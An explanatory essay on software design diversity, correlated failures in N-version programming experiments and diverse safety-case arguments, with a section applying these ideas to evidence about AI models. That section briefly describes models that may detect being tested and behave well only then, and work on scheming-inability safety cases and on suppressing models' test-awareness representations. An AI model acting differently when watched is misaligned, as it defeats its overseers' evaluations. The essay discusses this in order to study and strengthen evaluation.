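# Design diversity, correlated failure and multi-legged safety arguments: from software reliability to evidence about AI models

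## Why engineers use diverse versions and diverse arguments

Design diversity means building two or more parts of a system in different ways to do the same job, so that a mistake in one is less likely to appear in the others. Engineers use it mainly where a failure could kill people. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) lists railway interlocking, the flight controls of Airbus aircraft and reactor protection among its applications. Safety assessors have applied the idea to arguments, because a claim that a plant is safe looks stronger when two different lines of reasoning support it. Developers of AI models have recently begun to gather different kinds of evidence in a similar way. All of this depends on the second version or argument not failing in the same way as the first, and engineers have disagreed for decades about how far they can rely on that.

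### Why a second copy is not enough

Engineers have long duplicated hardware such as pumps and relays to protect against wear. This is effective because two identical parts rarely wear out at the same moment, so the second can take over while somebody repairs the first. Duplication does not protect against design faults. If the drawing puts a valve in the wrong place, every pump built from it has the same defect and fails in the same conditions. Software does not wear out, so its failures come from design faults. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, include errors in the specification as well as the code among these faults. Copying a program also copies its faults, so a situation that causes one copy to fail will do the same to any other copy that encounters it.

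Running identical copies of a program can still protect against some software failures. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of their software on loosely linked machines. This arrangement tolerated 82% of software failures, because many occur only in a passing state of the machine, and the two machines were rarely in the same state. It doesn't help when a programmer gets a formula wrong, because both copies will compute the same wrong answer from the same readings.

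Reliability engineers measure how much a fault matters by counting demands, the occasions on which a system has to act. For the protection system of a nuclear reactor, which acts only when the plant drifts toward danger, a demand might be one particular course of rising temperature and falling flow. In an experiment, a demand is one test input. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from those it will meet in use. A program that fails on a given demand will normally fail on it every time until somebody repairs the fault, so the randomness comes from which demand arrives next. If a program fails in only two situations, one making up 6 in 10,000 demands and the other 4 in 10,000, its pfd is 10 in 10,000, or one in a thousand.

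Showing that a single program has a low pfd takes a great deal of testing. According to Littlewood and colleagues, an assessor who wants 99% confidence that the pfd is no worse than one in a thousand must see about 4,600 demands without a failure. (A program with a pfd of exactly one in a thousand would have about a 1% chance of getting through that many.) The number rises to 46,000 for a pfd of one in ten thousand, which was the original requirement for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, though the regulator later accepted one in a thousand. Engineers therefore wanted diversity both to make a system more reliable and to let them show that it was reliable with less testing.

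### N-version programming and the one-in-a-million system

Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1978 as a software counterpart to the spare modules of fault-tolerant hardware. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) revives the method now that AI agents can write many programs cheaply, and describes its original form. Several teams write programs from one specification without consulting each other. All the programs, or versions, run in parallel on every input, and the system acts on the majority output. With three versions, the vote masks an error in any one of them. It may not mask a coincident failure, in which two or more versions fail on the same demand, because two matching wrong answers outvote the right one.

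A system that only has to shut something down can use two channels without a vote, where a channel is a redundant part that can do the safety task alone. In this 1-out-of-2 system, one working channel is enough, so protection fails only when both channels fail on the same demand. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) gives the example of the Sizewell B reactor. Its primary protection system contains about 100,000 lines of code, while its secondary system is much simpler, hard-wired and does not depend on software. Either system can trip the reactor, but either can also do so by mistake, so needless shutdowns may become more likely.

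The attraction of two channels is easiest to see in numbers. Let each channel, A and B, fail once in 1,000 demands. Then

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

Under independence, a failure of A carries no information about B. The second factor is still one in 1,000, and the pair fails once in 1,000,000 demands. At the other extreme, both channels fail on exactly the same demands. The second factor is then 1, the pair fails once in 1,000 demands, and the money spent on the second channel has bought nothing. Quite a small overlap already does a lot of damage. If B fails on only one in ten of the demands that defeat A, the pair fails once in 10,000 demands, which is ten times better than a single channel and a hundred times worse than the independent pair. (The overlap could also be zero, in which case the two never fail together, and the pair does better than independence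 would predict.)

Engineers could demonstrate high reliability with far less testing if they could multiply failure probabilities. By the testing rule above, directly demonstrating a failure rate of one in a million demands takes about 4.6 million demands without a failure. If the assessor could multiply the results, two failure-free tests of 4,600 demands each would be enough. Majority voting offers a similar benefit. If three versions each had a pfd of one in a thousand and failed independently, a majority would fail about three times in a million demands. Avizienis later generalized this in a reliability model, where the chance of a majority failing drops exponentially as the number of versions grows, provided that the versions fail independently and seldom.

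That proviso is ambiguous, because people use "independent" in two senses. Teams work independently when they do not communicate. Failures are statistically independent when the probability that both versions fail equals the product of their separate probabilities. According to Littlewood and colleagues, early practitioners seem to have assumed that using separate teams was reasonable grounds for claiming independent failures. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 with 27 separately written programs and found that it did not hold. Some projects also use forced diversity, which means requiring teams to use different programming languages, methods or testing regimes. They hope that teams who work differently will make different mistakes, but changing the language does not help when every team misreads the same sentence in the specification.

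Industry has not settled on whether to use diverse software. Airbus used it in the A320 and its successors, but the certification of those aircraft did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it regarded communication between software engineers and system engineers as an important defense against mistakes in the requirements, and keeping the teams apart would have restricted that communication. Separating teams can therefore lead to errors in the requirements that all the versions share. Littlewood and Rushby report massive flying experience with the Airbus systems and apparently no critical failure where diversity was in place. This record doesn't show how much diversity contributed, since a single version built with the same care might have done as well. Where experimenters could measure the gain, it was sometimes modest. In work that Anderson and colleagues published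 in 1985, a second version masked about 70% of the failures of the first, so the pair failed about 30% as often as one version alone.

### Two lines of argument for one claim

As well as building a reliable system, a developer has to persuade a regulator that it is reliable. In many industries, the developer does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. For example, a claim might be that a model cannot perform a particular harmful task. The evidence might be a set of test results, and the argument would have to explain why those tests were a fair measure of the model's ability to perform that task.

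An argument leg is one line of argument for a claim, made of evidence, assumptions and reasoning. Assessors worry about relying on a single leg for the same reason that designers worry about relying on a single channel. A mathematical proof that a program matches its formal specification gives little support for a safety claim if the specification misstates what the plant needs. A long run of successful tests likewise gives little support if the test inputs do not resemble real demands. More proofs or tests of the same sort would rely on the same assumptions, but a second leg with different assumptions might support the claim even if those are wrong.

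*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) collects cases in which engineers have built such pairs. The safety case for the Sizewell B software had one leg based on the quality of the development process and another based on direct examination of the finished system. A British defense standard pairs logical proof with statistics from testing. Guidance for air traffic equipment allows a complex main leg and a deliberately simple second one, similar to the design of the Sizewell channels themselves. Sometimes two teams of analysts examine the same evidence without talking to each other, much as separate teams of programmers write N-version software from one specification.

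In this parallel, confidence in an argument corresponds to the reliability of a system. Confidence is the probability that an assessor gives to a claim being true, and doubt is one minus that probability. Bloomfield and Littlewood call two legs independent if their doubts multiply as the pfds of independent channels do, so two legs that each justify 90% confidence would together justify 99%. They consider such independence unlikely in practice, and their full calculation depends on the probability that the assumptions of both legs are false together. They also mention a study by Henrion and Fischhoff, who looked at more than a century of published values for physical constants such as the speed of light and found that physicists had been overconfident about the accuracy of those values, even though rival researchers around the world could check the work.

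The parallel is limited because a pfd describes events in the world, while doubt describes an assessor's belief about one claim, which is either true or false. With enough test inputs, an experimenter can count how often two channels fail together. An assessor has no similar set of trials for counting how often a proof and a test campaign are both misleading, so any estimate of the link between them will rest largely on judgment.

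### Behavior and internals as evidence about an AI model

An assessor has less to work with for an AI model than for a reactor protection system. Lee and colleagues point out that developers train such models and discover afterwards what they can do, rather than engineering them line by line to a full specification. A proof that the code matches its specification is therefore hardly available as a leg of the safety argument, but two other kinds of evidence are.

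Behavioral evidence comes from what a model outputs or does in testing or use. For example, Google DeepMind argues in its "scheming inability" safety case that its models lack the abilities needed to pursue hidden aims against their overseers, relying heavily on tests of stealth and situational awareness. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) judged that the situational-awareness results gave moderate support to a narrow claim about the specific behaviors in the test suite. The reviewers also found that the items of evidence overlapped and were not independent, and that the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to deployment.

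Interpretability evidence comes from a model's internal computations, such as its activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output) or the features it has learned. Yalvaçer describes an example from the AI developer Anthropic in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. Anthropic's researchers used to look only for statements in the model's text that it was being tested. They now also examine its activations for signs that it represents the situation as a test without mentioning this in its text.

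The example shows why a developer would want both behavioral tests and internal readings. Good behavior in a test is weak support for a claim about real use if the model can distinguish the two, and its activations may show whether it does. Internal readings are not sufficient either. Lee and colleagues write that the internal mechanisms of large networks are not interpretable in causal or mechanistic terms, and even a more optimistic researcher has to trust the tool that translates activations into a readable form. Behavioral tests at least measure the conduct that the safety claim is about.

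How much confidence the two should support together is an open problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a ceiling on the confidence that a benchmark run can support when it finds nothing wrong. The paper has no such ceiling yet for interpretability findings, and no rule for combining ceilings across types of evidence.

Without such a rule, it is useful to ask what any two versions, checks or arguments share that could make both wrong at once. For separately written programs, the first thing to check is the common specification, which Bishop reports was the major cause of similar faults in most of the early experiments. The shared element may be harder to spot in evidence about an AI model. In one of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, Anthropic describes suppressing a model's internal representations of being evaluated and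 then running behavioral audits on the altered model. The audits provide behavioral evidence, but their value depends on whether interpretability work identified the right representations. If the researchers suppressed the wrong ones, the model could still detect that it was being tested and behave well for that reason. A clean audit would then seem to confirm the researchers' mistaken reading of the model's internals.

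## The Knight–Leveson experiment

Researchers had compared separately written programs before 1986, but nobody had designed an experiment to test whether their failures were independent. In two earlier studies, the researchers accepted an output as correct whenever both versions produced it, so they could not have noticed a mistake that both versions made. Knight and Leveson designed the experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* to test for independence. They needed many programs, a very large number of inputs, and a way to recognize wrong answers even when the programs agreed.

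### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The programmers were students in senior and graduate computer science classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a Pascal program for the launch interceptor problem, a simplified anti-missile task from an aerospace company. Each program reads up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results using rules supplied with the input and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

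Researchers at the Research Triangle Institute had already used this problem and found ambiguities in its specification. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove them. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other but let them consult textbooks and mathematicians, since separate companies would use the same reference works. Students emailed their questions, and if a question exposed a flaw in the specification, every programmer received the answer.

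Each student had 15 worked examples for debugging. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs, and Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program. Using the same test for every program might have filtered out faults that several programs shared. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) also mentions this when comparing the experiment with a 2026 rerun by AI coding agents.

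The accepted programs ran on one million random inputs between May and September 1984. For each input, a program produced a launch decision and 240 intermediate values, all true or false. Knight and Leveson used a reference program as the oracle, the standard for judging whether an output is correct. It had already been through several million tests in the earlier study. They recorded a failure if any of the 241 values differed from the oracle's or if the program stopped with an error. This comparison could not reveal a fault that the oracle shared with all 27 versions, but any such fault would only have added to the coincident failures.

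Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, such as a new object entering the field of view. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million would take about twenty years.

### Ten times too many coincident failures

The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Even the worst failed on only 9,656 inputs, slightly less than 1%. Most of the programs did better than their programmers had predicted. However, two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. Exactly two failed in 551 of these cases, three in 343, and four or more in 361, including two cases in which eight failed.

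Some of this would happen by chance. Twenty-seven programs form 351 pairs, and independent programs must occasionally fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson therefore calculated how often it should happen. Let p1, p2, … p27 be the failure rates of the programs. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − p27).

The chance that exactly one fails is

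P1 = P0 × [p1/(1 − p1) + p2/(1 − p2) + … + p27/(1 − p27)],

where each term in the brackets replaces one program's chance of succeeding with its chance of failing. All the remaining probability belongs to inputs that defeat more than one program:

Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1.

The paper does not give the expected number of coincident failures, but its table of failure rates is enough to calculate it. P0 is about 0.98117 and P1 is about 0.01871, which leaves about 0.000127 for Pmore. If the programs failed independently, about 127 of the million inputs would make more than one program fail. (Working backward from the published test statistic gives 126.) The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many.

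To check whether chance could explain the gap, Knight and Leveson used the statistic

z = (K − n × Pmore) / √(n × Pmore × (1 − Pmore)),

where n is the number of inputs and K is the number that defeated two or more programs. It measures the excess in standard deviations, each of which is about 11 inputs here. If the failures were independent, z would exceed 2.33 only 1% of the time. Its value was 100.51, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence. With a million inputs, a test like this can detect quite a small departure from independence, so the tenfold excess is a better guide to the practical damage than the size of z.

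That excess is an average over pairs that behaved very differently. The paper tabulates how often each Virginia program failed together with each Irvine program. Virginia's version 8 failed 323 times, and Irvine's version 20 failed on all of those inputs, so it would have been useless as a backup for version 8. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. Irvine's version 24 failed 260 times but never on the same input as any Virginia program. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a local teacher or habit can't explain them.

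### The mistakes that programmers shared

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults. Some were ordinary slips, such as writing y[i] instead of y[j]. One program passed the acceptance test with that slip, which then caused 1,297 failures. But about half of the faults involved two or more programs, and these were generally more obscure.

Four programmers made the same mistake when comparing angles. The specification required programs to compute the angles and compare them using a supplied function that ignored very small differences, but these programmers compared the cosines instead. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic for angles between 0 and 180 degrees, but they can give different results when precision is limited. For example, the cosines of 0.1 and 0.2 degrees differ by less than 0.00001, so a function that ignores differences of that size treats the two angles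 as equal. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

More than one programmer also made a mistake in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by taking one point as a corner and measuring the angle to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is zero, with both other points on the same side of the corner, or 180 degrees, with the corner between them. These programmers forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program but only 37 in another, because the two used different methods elsewhere. Whenever the second program failed for this reason, so did the first. On the inputs affected by this mistake, running both programs would have been no safer than running the better one alone.

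Knight and Leveson attribute the first mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the second to an incomplete analysis of the geometry. In their opinion, none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity, inconsistency or gap in the specification, which had already been used in an earlier experiment. In most of the early experiments, by contrast, the specification was the main source of similar faults. They also suggest that testing may leave behind a higher proportion of shared faults, because compilers and tests catch random slips more easily than common misconceptions.

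Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, later identified the faults that caused each version's failures. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggested that parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases, the errors looked different but the programs still failed together, because certain inputs cause trouble in several parts of the solution. For example, three points that almost coincide might cause an error in an angle calculation in one program and in a circle calculation in another. Under Eckhardt and Lee's (1985) probability model, failures are dependent whenever some inputs are more likely than others to cause mistakes.

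Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes to the development environment would do little to reduce such faults. According to Prokop, of NASA, they counted using different programming languages among these changes. All 27 programs were in Pascal, so they inferred this from the nature of the faults.

The launch interceptor problem may also have exaggerated the dependence. Bishop points out that it contains many logical OR operations, in which one true value makes the result true. Suppose two programs contain unrelated faults, each of which corrupts one value going into an OR. On most inputs, some other value is true and hides both errors. When all the other values are false, both errors can appear at once, so the visible failures coincide more often than the errors inside the programs do. Bishop reports that this masking could multiply coincident failures by ten or a hundred in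 the launch interceptor problem, which might make it a worst case. The tenfold excess falls within that range, so it is not a reliable estimate for programs that mostly do arithmetic. Masking cannot explain all of the dependence, however, because some programmers clearly made the same mistake.

### The dispute with Avizienis

In their 1986 paper, Knight and Leveson concluded only that failures were not independent for this problem, so a calculation that assumed independence could overstate a system's reliability. They advised engineers to wait for more evidence before relying on such a calculation to justify using N-version programming in crucial systems. Avizienis, the UCLA computer scientist who had helped develop the method, and several of his former students repeatedly criticized the experiment over the next few years. Knight and Leveson eventually answered their objections one by one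 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The main complaint was about how the students had worked. Avizienis described N-version programming as a rigorous development process and said that Knight and Leveson had measured only their own "casual programming process." He conjectured that his methods would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his published definition, which was to write N versions independently. They also defended the quality of the programs, citing an average failure rate of 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an earlier UCLA experiment by Kelly. They acknowledged that Kelly may have chosen unusually difficult inputs.

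Joseph, another of the former students, objected that 200 acceptance cases were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would be inadequate for such software, but the 200 cases only checked whether a program was fit for the experiment, and the students had already tested their programs themselves. Knight and Leveson also doubted that more testing would have made the failures independent. In a study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. A plausible reason is that someone who overlooks a special case when writing a program may also overlook it when writing the tests.

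These replies show that the programs were good by the standards of comparable experiments, but not that a stricter process would have left just as many shared faults. Later work gives Avizienis some support. Bishop describes a flight-control experiment with Rockwell that used a revised form of the UCLA process. Its developers found no specification-related faults after acceptance testing, and no fault appeared in more than two of the 12 versions. They also tested the programs much more extensively than earlier experimenters had, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the process.

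The critics also argued that the launch interceptor problem was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was six pages long, while the one for UCLA's flight-control experiment was 64. Knight and Leveson answered that both problems were tiny by industrial standards, since even a medium-sized industrial program has at least 50,000 lines. They had already accepted in their original paper that the result applied only to small components, because many faults in large systems arise where components connect. They added that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left programmers less freedom to produce different designs than the shorter specification did.

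Knight and Leveson pointed out that UCLA had also used students, though it paid them and had them work in pairs over a summer. They accepted that professionals might produce different results but saw no obvious reason to expect fewer coincident failures. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional programming experience. The failures of that participant's program correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience. This single case is weak evidence about professionals in general, but it counts against the idea that only beginners share mistakes.

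Avizienis and Lyu claimed that their six-version experiment had produced different results. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair among them, and later testing found five more faults, with one further identical pair. Knight and Leveson objected that these were counts of faults, whereas independence concerns failures. The UCLA papers gave no failure rates and did not test for independence. The launch interceptor programs show that a count of identical faults can mislead. Four programmers made the same cosine mistake, but it rarely made two programs fail at once. Many of the faults that did cause coincident failures looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs.

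The final disagreement was over what counts as a failure. Joseph argued that a voting system produces a wrong result only when a majority of versions make similar errors, because different wrong answers will not form a majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has still failed. They also repeated the vote separately for each output value and got identical results. How much the distinction matters depends on the application. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between two programs disconnected the slat and flap control, but the aircraft could still land safely. In a system with no safe fallback, a split vote may be as dangerous as a wrong answer.

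### NASA's twenty versions

Knight and Leveson's strongest reply was that another experiment had reached the same conclusion. NASA sponsored that experiment, its development method was close to UCLA's, and Kelly, one of the critics, was among the researchers. *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance* describes how 20 teams of two at four American universities wrote the programs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) compares the programs' reliability with what would be expected if they failed independently.

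The programs processed readings from eight accelerometers on an aircraft or spacecraft. They had to estimate its acceleration even after some sensors had failed, which meant working out which sensors to ignore. Cai, Lyu and Vouk report in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that the programs first went through 75 acceptance cases and 1,196 certification cases, and then ran on 920,746 further inputs. The researchers recorded 21,173 coincident failures of two versions and 372 of three or more. As many as eight versions failed together on some inputs.

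The specification mattered more here than in the launch interceptor experiment. It was new and contained mistakes, and Bishop reports that each team asked an average of about 150 questions. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* lists 61 distinct faults from the system testing of 20 programs, less than 12% of them positively correlated. Some shared faults appeared in as many as 14 versions, but most were trivial and proper testing would have caught them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. The NASA result is therefore good evidence that programs written by separate teams fail together under a more disciplined process, but weaker evidence that they would do so with a correct, unambiguous specification.

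Different faults also caused coincident failures in the NASA programs. Bishop describes two dissimilar faults in the code that detects broken sensors. Either could make a program use too many or too few sensors. Both were likely to have an effect when a sensor broke, so the programs tended to fail in the same bursts.

Estimates of how much voting helped in this experiment vary widely. Knight and Leveson's reply gives an average failure rate of 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, a thirtyfold improvement, while Bishop cites an estimate of fourfold. He also reports that 60% to 80% of the possible trios of versions masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, while one in ten reduced failures by 20% or less.

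In 2002, Cai and colleagues repeated the exercise in Hong Kong with 34 teams of four undergraduates and a corrected specification. Thirty of the programs passed all 100,000 operational tests. The other four produced 57 coincident failures, each involving only two programs. If the programs had failed independently, their separate failure counts would imply about 63 coincident failures (again by simple arithmetic). The total was therefore close to what chance would produce, but the counts for individual pairs were not. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, when independence would predict about eight. Versions 22 and 29 never failed together, when it would predict about 17. Version 29 failed only in exceptional states, and version 22 failed mostly outside them.

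Cai and colleagues regard these results as support for N-version programming. On their simplest estimate, an average trio is about 15,000 times as reliable as a single version. That figure is too high because they divided the 57 coincident failures by the number of possible trios, even though each pair of programs belongs to 32 different trios. Correcting this reduces the improvement to roughly 450 times, which is still large. The improvement depends heavily on the 30 programs that never failed, since most trios contain at least two of them.

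### Three ordinary versions or one good one

Coincident failures reduce the value of extra versions but do not necessarily eliminate it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated the benefit of majority voting from the launch interceptor data. An average program failed 698 times in a million inputs, while an average trio failed only 37 times, a nineteenfold improvement. If the same programs had failed independently, an average trio would have failed about once in a million inputs, an improvement of about 640 times (arithmetic from the published failure rates). An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the trio's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

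In 1997, Hatton argued that this kind of gain justified the cost. According to Littlewood and colleagues, he compared spending a fixed budget on three versions of ordinary quality with spending it on one state-of-the-art version. He held that the three versions together would be more reliable, even allowing for coincident failures, and expected their advantage to grow as the reliability target rose.

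Littlewood and colleagues tested that last expectation by removing the worst launch interceptor programs one at a time, to imitate a better development process. With all 27 programs, voting reduced failures by a factor of 19. The factor fell to 7 after they removed four programs, then rose unevenly to 92 after they removed 15. This broadly fits Hatton's argument. However, the remaining trios hardly ever failed by then, so the factor of 92 rests on very few failures.

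The NASA data show a different trend. Littlewood and colleagues compared single versions with trios in six situations, which differed in how many sensors had already failed and whether another failed during the test. The table gives failures per million inputs.

| Sensors already failed | Another fails during the test | One version | Majority of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 73 | 17 | 4.3 times |
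| 0 | Yes | 472 | 140 | 3.4 times |
| 1 | No | 38 | 18 | 2.1 times |
| 1 | Yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
| 2 | No | 83 | 17 | 4.9 times |
| 2 | Yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times |

Voting helped most in the two situations where single versions were least reliable. Where they were most reliable, it only halved the number of failures. The differences between rows also help explain why overall estimates for the NASA experiment vary so much, since they depend on how often each situation occurs. Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to answer Hatton's question. Their preliminary modeling suggested that dependence could either increase or decrease as programs improve, so they rejected his general rule without claiming the opposite.

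The 15 best launch interceptor programs averaged 31 failures per million inputs, slightly better than the average voting trio drawn from all 27. A developer who could reliably avoid the 12 worst programs would therefore have needed only one of the rest. But all 27 had passed their acceptance tests, and it took a million further inputs to identify the worst ones. Voting helps partly because it protects a developer who has unknowingly picked a bad program.

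A developer cannot learn from either experiment how often two particular programs will fail together. In the launch interceptor data, the overlap between two programs' failures ranged from none to complete, so an average over pairs is little help in certifying a particular pair. Littlewood and colleagues consider this dependence no easier to measure than the reliability of the whole system. Regulators interpret the requirement for critical airliner systems as no more than one failure in a billion hours of flight, or in a billion events such as landings. Knight and Leveson wrote in their reply that nobody had shown that N-version programming could guarantee this.

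## Why separately written programs still fail together

The launch interceptor data showed that independence failed for one problem, but not whether it would fail in other projects. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already given a general reason to expect that it would. Eckhardt and Lee proved that even in the most favorable case, where the teams have no influence on each other, the versions will fail together more often than independence predicts if some demands are harder to program for than others.

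### The difficulty of a demand

Eckhardt and Lee treat writing a program as a random draw from the population of all programs that a given development process might produce, each with some probability of being the one that a team delivers. Nobody could list these programs. Eckhardt and Lee use the population to represent the fact that a team with slightly different members or a different schedule might have made different mistakes.

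The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn from this population fails on demand x. Eckhardt and Lee called it the "intensity of coincident errors." Littlewood and colleagues illustrate it with a population of four programs, which teams would produce with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The first three programs fail on one demand, so its difficulty is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. Only the first program fails on another demand, which therefore has a difficulty of 0.1. A change in the development process, such as better testing, would change the four probabilities and therefore the difficulties.

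The reason for a failure makes no difference to θ. If different mistakes make two programs fail on the same demand, as happened in the launch interceptor experiment, both mistakes add to that demand's difficulty. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that developers who went to similar schools and use the same reference books may have the same blind spots. These blind spots make certain demands difficult for all the teams, even if they never communicate.

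Let Q(x) be the probability that the next demand is x. The chance that a random program fails on a random demand is then the average difficulty, in which common demands count for more than rare ones:

E[θ] = the sum, over all demands x, of Q(x) × θ(x).

This is also the average pfd of a single version.

### From one version to two

Suppose that two teams each draw a program from the population, and neither draw affects the other. On a particular demand x, each program fails with probability θ(x), so

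P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².

The failures are independent as long as the demand is fixed. In use, however, nobody knows which demand will come next, so the pfd of the pair is an average over all of them:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = the sum, over all demands x, of Q(x) × θ(x)².

Someone who multiplies the two pfds does these steps in the opposite order, averaging the difficulty first and then squaring it, which gives (E[θ])². The difference between the two results is the variance of θ, a measure of how widely difficulty varies around its average:

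Var(θ) = E[(θ − E[θ])²] = E[θ²] − (E[θ])².

Rearranging this gives Eckhardt and Lee's result for two versions:

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

A variance is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if θ has the same value on every demand that can occur. Independence therefore requires every demand to be equally difficult. Otherwise, multiplying the pfds makes the pair look more reliable than it is.

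The size of the error can be large. Suppose that 1% of demands have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have a difficulty of 0.0001. Then

E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011, and

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.0001.

If the two versions failed independently, the pair would fail about 1.2 times in a million demands. It actually fails about 100 times, some 80 times as often. The second version is still worth having, since one version alone would fail about 1,100 times.

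Littlewood and colleagues explain the dependence by what an observer learns from a failure. Before a demand arrives, the chance that the second program will fail on it is 0.11%. If the first program fails, there is a 91% chance that the demand is a hard one, because hard demands cause 1,000 of the 1,100 failures in the example. The chance that the second program also fails is therefore about 9%, even though no fault has passed from one team to the other.

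How much the second version helps depends on how hard the hard demands are. In the example with four possible programs, two of the demands have difficulties of 0.6 and 0.7. The average pfd is 0.0058 for a single version and 0.0037 for a pair, so the second version prevents only about a third of the failures.

Eckhardt and Lee also derived a formula for majority voting. With three versions, the vote goes wrong on a demand of difficulty θ with probability

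3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³.

When θ is 0.1, the probability that a majority of three versions fails is 0.028, so voting helps. When θ is 0.6, it is about 0.65, so three versions do worse on that demand than one. Adding many more versions makes a wrong majority on that demand almost certain. A 1-out-of-2 system avoids this problem because its probability of failure, θ², is never larger than θ.

Other modelers had tried to allow for dependence by adding a single correlation factor to the independence formula. Eckhardt and Lee used a function instead, because they doubted that one number could be enough when the chance of failing together probably varies from input to input.

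### Two methods with different hard demands

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams draw from the same population. With forced diversity, the teams use different methods and may therefore find different demands difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. Let θA(x) be the difficulty of demand x for programs written with method A, and θB(x) its difficulty for method B. If the teams still work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over demands gives

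P(both fail) = E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is the average of (θA − E[θA]) × (θB − E[θB]). It is positive if demands that are unusually hard for one method tend to be hard for the other too. It is negative if hard demands for A tend to be easy for B, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent. When the two methods have the same difficulty function, the covariance becomes the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

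To continue the example, suppose that each method has a difficulty of 0.1 on 1% of demands and 0.0001 on the rest. If the hard demands do not overlap, 1% are hard only for A, another 1% are hard only for B, and 98% are easy for both. The chance that both fail is

0.02 × 0.1 × 0.0001 + 0.98 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.0000002,

or about 2 in 10 million. That is roughly a sixth of the independence figure. The table shows how quickly this advantage disappears as the hard demands begin to overlap.

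| Share of A's hard demands that are also hard for B | Both fail, per million demands | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | One sixth |
| 1 in 100 | 1.2 | Equal |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 8 times |
| Half | 50 | 41 times |
| All | 100 | 83 times |

An engineer claiming independence for this pair would have to show that no more than one in a hundred of A's hard demands is also hard for B, not just that the methods differ a great deal.

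There is little evidence that real methods achieve a negative covariance. A review by Littlewood and colleagues reports that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the launch interceptor data and a negative one in an experiment where Knight and Ammann deliberately planted errors in programs. The review calls the second case rather contrived. Establishing the negative correlation also required 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, which no real project would have.

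Forced diversity can be worthwhile even with a positive covariance. The square of θA − θB is never negative, so on every demand

θA × θB ≤ (θA² + θB²) / 2.

Averaged over demands, a mixed pair therefore fails no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If an engineer has no reason to think one uniform pair is better than the other, the mixed pair is the sensible choice. Littlewood and Miller also proved that, all other things being equal, a system that needs only one working channel should spread its channels as evenly as possible over the available methods. With five channels and three methods, two A's, two B's and a C are better than three A's, a B and a C.

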